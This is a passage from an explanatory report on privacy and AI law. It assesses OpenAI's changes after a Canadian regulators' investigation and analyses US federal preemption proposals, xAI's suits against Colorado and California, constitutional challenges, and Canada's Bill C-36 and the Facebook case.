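| Clearer data exports and a fuller help article | Promises name no country | Caused | The regulators criticised the old versions and agreed deadlines for new ones |
| Summary of training data | Public web page | Caused | California has required one since January 2026 |
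| Google's photo tools withheld | Illinois and Texas | Probably caused | Google left out the same states in 2018; both tools use face recognition |
| Formal retention policy | ChatGPT | Hastened | OpenAI was still drafting it when the regulators asked |
| Opt-out that keeps chat history | ChatGPT users generally | Hastened at most | OpenAI introduced it in April 2024, during the investigation |
| Opt-out on phone browsers without an account | People using ChatGPT this way | Hastened | OpenAI fixed the missing setting in November 2025, after the preliminary report |
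| Masking filter | All current ChatGPT models | Hastened at most | OpenAI adopted it during the investigation, but probably before the preliminary report |
| Setting to turn off history and training | ChatGPT users generally | Recorded | OpenAI introduced it before the joint inquiry and soon after the Italian order |
| Retirement of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Everyone | Recorded | OpenAI retired them in July 2024 and April 2025 and had newer models |
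| Web search in ChatGPT | ChatGPT users generally | Recorded | It is a general product feature, which OpenAI later also used for corrections |

The masking filter is the most important change and the hardest to classify. If OpenAI used the filter throughout the development of the models it was running when it answered the preliminary report in September 2025, it must have built the filter well before then, and probably before it read the regulators' criticisms. But it had known since 2023 that four Canadian offices were examining its training data. It also had other reasons to build one, including European law and the risk that a model would repeat someone's phone number. The investigation may have led OpenAI to finish the filter sooner or use it more widely, but only the company's internal records could show this.

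The retirement of the old models is easier to classify because the regulators did not cause it. Developers regularly replace their models with better ones. The federal office counted the retirement among its reasons for accepting OpenAI's commitments, and the regulators could fairly conclude that it ended one use of unlawfully collected information.

The product also influenced how the law was applied. The federal office accepted implied consent partly because ChatGPT and its competitors had changed what people expect.

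Most of the changes in the table that came out of the joint investigation respond to recommendations that all four offices made together, so nobody can separate the provinces' influence from the federal office's. The demands based only on provincial law are easier to trace. They concern consent for scraped text in British Columbia and Alberta, and default settings and the retention of old data in Quebec. OpenAI's published commitments do not meet any of these demands.

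## Federal preemption, court challenges and reform

A developer that finds a state rule too costly can also try to get rid of it. In the United States, Congress can override state laws (known as preemption), and courts can strike them down. Canada's Parliament can rewrite the federal privacy statute, but it cannot amend the provincial ones that operate alongside it.

How easily Congress could preempt a state law depends mainly on whether the law singles out AI. California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, applies only to developers of generative AI, so Congress could preempt it with one sentence about state laws on AI development. The CCPA applies to any business above its thresholds, whether or not it trains AI models, so Congress could displace it only with much broader wording or with a federal privacy law meant to replace it.

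### The December 2025 executive order

In November 2025, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which does not cancel any state law. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). It also told the Commerce Department to list the onerous laws.

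The order has had more effect as a threat than in court. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for the list, but Virginia's legislators held back on AI bills partly for fear of losing the broadband money, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, found no indication that the White House had sued a state or withheld money under the order. But Broadband Breakfast mentions a Justice Department suit over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the state repealed before any court ruled.

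The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. That description fits most of the CCPA and the Colorado Privacy Act. AB 2013 is a more likely target because the order focuses particularly on laws that compel AI companies to disclose information.

### Can a president or an agency displace state law?

EPIC, the privacy group that opposed California's cuts, has contested each of these federal actions. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote four days after the order that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but an instruction to the attorney general is not a law that binds the states. The task force can only ask a judge to find that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute.

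On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The proposal treats laws such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC responded that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

EPIC's answer is slightly too broad, because a formal FTC rule can override a state law that conflicts with it. But a policy statement is not a rule, and a court would decide for itself whether a conflict existed. The preemption theory fits privacy law poorly, because a company can give people access to their data, or tell them that software rejected their application, without deceiving anyone. States have also enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside the FTC's for decades.

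Therefore, only Congress could remove these laws wholesale. It came closest in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The moratorium would have covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), so it threatened the rules on hiring and lending software in California and Colorado. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

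### The June 2026 draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits.

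According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft defined development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". The draft did not bar state laws of "general applicability" or state rules on what happens after a company deploys a model. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists consumer privacy among the general laws that would survive, along with civil rights, workplace protections and copyright. It lists California's AB 2013 among the laws that would not survive, on the ground that the law burdens start-ups and open-source developers as well as frontier companies.

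The definition would also cover some rules about users' conversations. A developer fine-tunes its next model on users' chats before deploying that model, so the draft would probably have blocked a state chatbot law that turned off such training by default. A state law requiring every online service to start with its most confidential settings, as Quebec does, would probably survive because it is general, although it would have the same effect on the developer. State legislators who want to limit training therefore have a reason to do it through privacy law.

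Many state laws don't separate development from deployment, as the Future of Privacy Forum observes. Some require documentation or risk assessments before a system is used in hiring. Commentators also disagreed about how much state law the June draft would preempt. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft's safety rules the best federal proposal so far but its preemption so broad that the draft would do more harm than good. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that Bullock overlooked the word "model", which limits the preemption to model development and leaves states free to regulate other AI development. Training on personal information is model development on either reading, so the dispute makes little difference to privacy law.

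Opponents objected to any preemption. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the floor on state AI legislation "into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act's savings clauses

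Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its preemption clause drops the general ban on regulating development. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and no longer mentions AB 2013.

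Four savings clauses protect the states' power to adopt or enforce:

- "generally applicable laws" and other requirements that "do not target artificial intelligence developers";
- rules on "the use or deployment of AI systems by deployers or users", including through privacy laws, provided that states impose "no substantive obligations" on developers regarding model development, training, evaluation or release;
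- laws that protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI systems;
- rules on the "procurement or use of AI systems by State governments".

A developer might use the proviso in the clause about deployers to argue that a privacy law requiring consent before training imposes an obligation about training, and so loses its protection from preemption. The better reading is that the proviso limits only one exception. The bill would preempt nothing outside its three areas, and consent has little to do with catastrophic risk. A general privacy law could also rely on the first clause, which has no such proviso.

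The definition of a developer is also wide. It includes any company that trains or owns a model for its own use and excludes only companies that are "solely" deployers. An employer that trained its own screening model would count as a developer, although this would matter only within the three areas.

The table gives the likely effect of each proposal on the laws that bear most on general-purpose models.

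| State law | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013's training-data summaries | Blocked | Blocked | Probably survive |
| General rights of access, correction and deletion | Probably survive | Survive | Survive |
| California's risk assessments for training ADMT | Probably blocked | Uncertain: a privacy rule that applies before deployment | Survive |
| Connecticut's notice about training language models | Probably blocked | Uncertain: an AI-specific clause in a general privacy law | Survives |
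| Colorado's documentation duties for developers | Blocked | Uncertain: they cover training data but apply to products on sale | Probably survive |
| California's and Colorado's duties for deployers | Blocked | Survive | Survive |

Neither 2026 proposal would have relieved employers of their duties to rejected applicants. The laws most at risk from the June draft were those that imposed duties on developers.

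None of this has become law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will then control the House.

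Trahan has already changed position on the central issue. On 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would stand if it protected people more than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law is more protective. The laws are hard to compare when one requires an audit and another gives individuals a right to sue, and companies would probably take the dispute to court.

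### A federal privacy law

A federal privacy statute would threaten the CCPA and the Colorado Privacy Act more than any of these AI bills would, because such statutes are usually written partly to replace state laws. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act cleared a House committee 53 to 2 in 2022. It would have displaced most general state privacy laws while sparing a few, including Illinois' biometric statute. California's leaders objected that their residents would lose protection, and the full House never voted on the bill. A 2024 successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in committee.

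The 2022 bill also excluded publicly available information, so it would not have helped people whose posts a developer had scraped. It would have had more effect on chats, because it allowed companies to collect and use only the data they needed for specified purposes. A federal law like this could weaken Californians' rights against developers while giving people in states without a privacy law such rights for the first time.

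### The case against fifty sets of rules

Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot build one model to fifty specifications. Trump warned of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the argument that consistent national standards better support innovation and reduce fragmentation. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House's March 2026 legislative framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and asks Congress to stop states from regulating it.

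The argument for federal preemption is strongest for pre-training, because one state's limit on scraped text would in practice apply in the other 49, whose voters had no say in it. It is much weaker for notices, opt-outs and explanations, which companies already vary by location. Few American privacy rules have imposed enough of a burden to justify preemption, since California and Colorado exclude so much public text. Differences between state laws mostly affect deployers, who must work out whether the same hiring software triggers duties in Denver but not in Los Angeles, and the FRONTIER Act would not help them.

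Critics of preemption reply that states have acted while Congress has not. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. The June draft fell short of that standard on training data, because it would have removed AB 2013 without requiring most developers to disclose anything about the data they use.

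### xAI's two lawsuits

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has gone to court against both Colorado and California.

xAI sued in April 2026 to stop Colorado from enforcing its 2024 AI Act, which would have required developers and deployers to guard against discrimination. xAI argued, among other things, that the Act would force it to change its model's output and would regulate business outside the state. No judge has ruled on those arguments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the attorney general agreed to delay enforcement and filed a joint motion with xAI, and the court granted it.

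The legislature then replaced the Act and dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, along with most of what xAI had challenged. A free-speech challenge to the new law would have to focus on its required disclosures, which are easier for a state to defend.

The court's order covers both the old Act and any legislation from the same session "replacing or amending" it. The attorney general may not start enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a new request from xAI for an injunction, which the company had until 11 June to file. A pending request could therefore delay enforcement of the 2026 law past its start date of 1 January 2027. The attorney general's department has nevertheless kept drafting rules for that date.

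xAI sued California at the end of December 2025, days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that the required summaries would force it to give away trade secrets, compel it to speak, and leave it guessing how much detail was enough. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge noted that xAI had not alleged that its datasets, or its methods of cleaning them, were actually different from its competitors'. That was a decision about a preliminary injunction, so xAI could still win with better evidence. The June draft would have given the company by statute what the judge had denied it.

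### Free speech and interstate commerce

These two constitutional arguments are available against almost any state law on AI, but they have different strengths against different duties.

American courts treat many uses of information as speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors. A developer could cite the case to challenge a state ban on training AI models on public posts. California and Colorado have largely avoided such challenges because their privacy laws exclude much public information, which also makes scraping easier.

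Courts are more tolerant of laws that require businesses to state plain facts about their products. AB 2013 seems close to that category, since it requires developers to disclose facts such as the number of data points in a dataset. States have more difficulty defending laws that require companies to make contested judgments. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not require online services to assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful material. CalPrivacy's risk assessments concern how a business handles personal information, which should make them easier to defend, but a developer could object to having to weigh its own product's harms against its benefits.

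The interstate-commerce argument relies on a constitutional doctrine that stops states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or excessively burdening national trade. The argument is weaker for AI than it sounds, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all the farms were in other states, and producers argued that California's rule would govern the whole industry because they could not easily separate the meat bound for that state. The Court held that effects outside the state were not enough to invalidate the law.

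A developer with one set of weights is in a similar position to those producers. It would have to show that the burden on commerce clearly exceeded the local benefit, and several justices doubted that judges can compare the two at all. The argument is stronger against a state law that regulates conduct with no connection to the state, such as a ban on a company training on anyone's data anywhere.

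### How Canada divides the field

Canada's system works almost in reverse, because the federal cabinet can exempt organisations from PIPEDA for activity inside a province whose own privacy law is "substantially similar". It has done so for Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The provincial law then applies, but PIPEDA still covers banks, airlines, telecommunications companies and information that crosses borders. Because the laws are not identical, the federal and three provincial privacy regulators could reach different results on the same scraped text.

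Canada's federal government is trying to replace PIPEDA. Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June 2026, would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. It is the third attempt, after bills from 2020 and 2022 failed to become law. On 19 September, two days before Parliament returned, the bill was still at first reading and needed committee review, a Senate vote and royal assent (Rijo, 2026, in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*).

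The bill would give federal law the enforcement powers it lacks. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would take over private-sector oversight from the OPC and could make binding orders. According to *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026), the commission could fine a company up to 3% of its global revenue or C$10 million, whichever is greater, and individuals could sue. For OpenAI, 3% of reported 2025 revenue would be about US$390 million, between Quebec's administrative and penal maximums.

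C-36 would go further than Quebec's law on automated decisions in one respect. It covers systems that make predictions or recommendations as well as decisions, and lets a person ask for an explanation when the effect on them is legal or similarly significant. If an Ontario landlord asked a model to recommend tenants and then read every file before choosing, the landlord might owe a rejected applicant an explanation under C-36. A Quebec landlord who did the same would owe none under section 12.1, because a person had assessed each applicant.

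The bill would also let people have their information disposed of, for example when an organisation handled it unlawfully. Unlike California's deletion right, this right would also cover information the person did not supply. To dispose of information means to "permanently and irreversibly delete personal information or to anonymize it". A filter that stops a chatbot from repeating someone's details would do neither, so a developer would have to argue that the model's weights contain no personal information.

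### Would Bill C-36 settle the dispute over scraped data?

Consent would remain the default under C-36, but the conditions would be stricter than PIPEDA's. An organisation would have to explain in plain language its purposes and methods, the reasonably foreseeable consequences, the types of information involved and who else would receive it. A developer cannot easily explain all this to people whose posts it scrapes, so OpenAI's reliance on implied consent, which the OPC accepted, could become harder to justify.

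Rijo reports that the bill would add exceptions to consent, including for fraud prevention and certain business activities. Whether pre-training fits one of them will depend on the final wording. The 2022 bill's exception for business activities applied only if a reasonable person would expect the collection or use. If the new exception worked the same way, a developer would still have to argue about what people expect when they post online, as OpenAI did with the regulators, but would no longer have to argue that those expectations amount to consent.

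None of this would change the consent rules in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec, which OpenAI failed to meet. If C-36 made scraping easier to justify under federal law, the gap between federal and provincial rules would widen, and a developer could comply with the law in Ontario while breaking it in British Columbia. Only the provincial legislatures can change the provincial rules to close that gap.

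British Columbia's commissioner relied on one of the exemption orders to answer OpenAI's claim that PIPEDA overrides the provincial statute. If the federal government did not carry that order over to the new Act, OpenAI's claim would become much stronger.

### The Facebook case

The Supreme Court of Canada may affect the federal rules sooner than Parliament does. *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada* concerns a personality-quiz app that collected information about its users and their Facebook friends. Some of that information reached the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. The Federal Court dismissed the commissioner's case for lack of evidence, but the Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The Supreme Court had not ruled by early July 2026.

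The appeal court held that the friends never had a chance to give meaningful consent, because they learned nothing about the app before it took their information. The friends are in a similar position to people whom others describe in forum posts. If the Supreme Court agrees, the OPC will find it harder to defend its view that a developer can have implied consent for text about someone who does not know the text exists.

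The Supreme Court's view of evidence could matter as much. The trial judge wanted proof of what users actually understood, such as expert testimony, while the appeal court thought judges could decide what a reasonable person would have understood. In the OpenAI investigation, the regulators likewise reasoned about people's expectations without surveying them. A ruling that regulators need direct evidence would help any developer that challenged such findings in the Federal Court.
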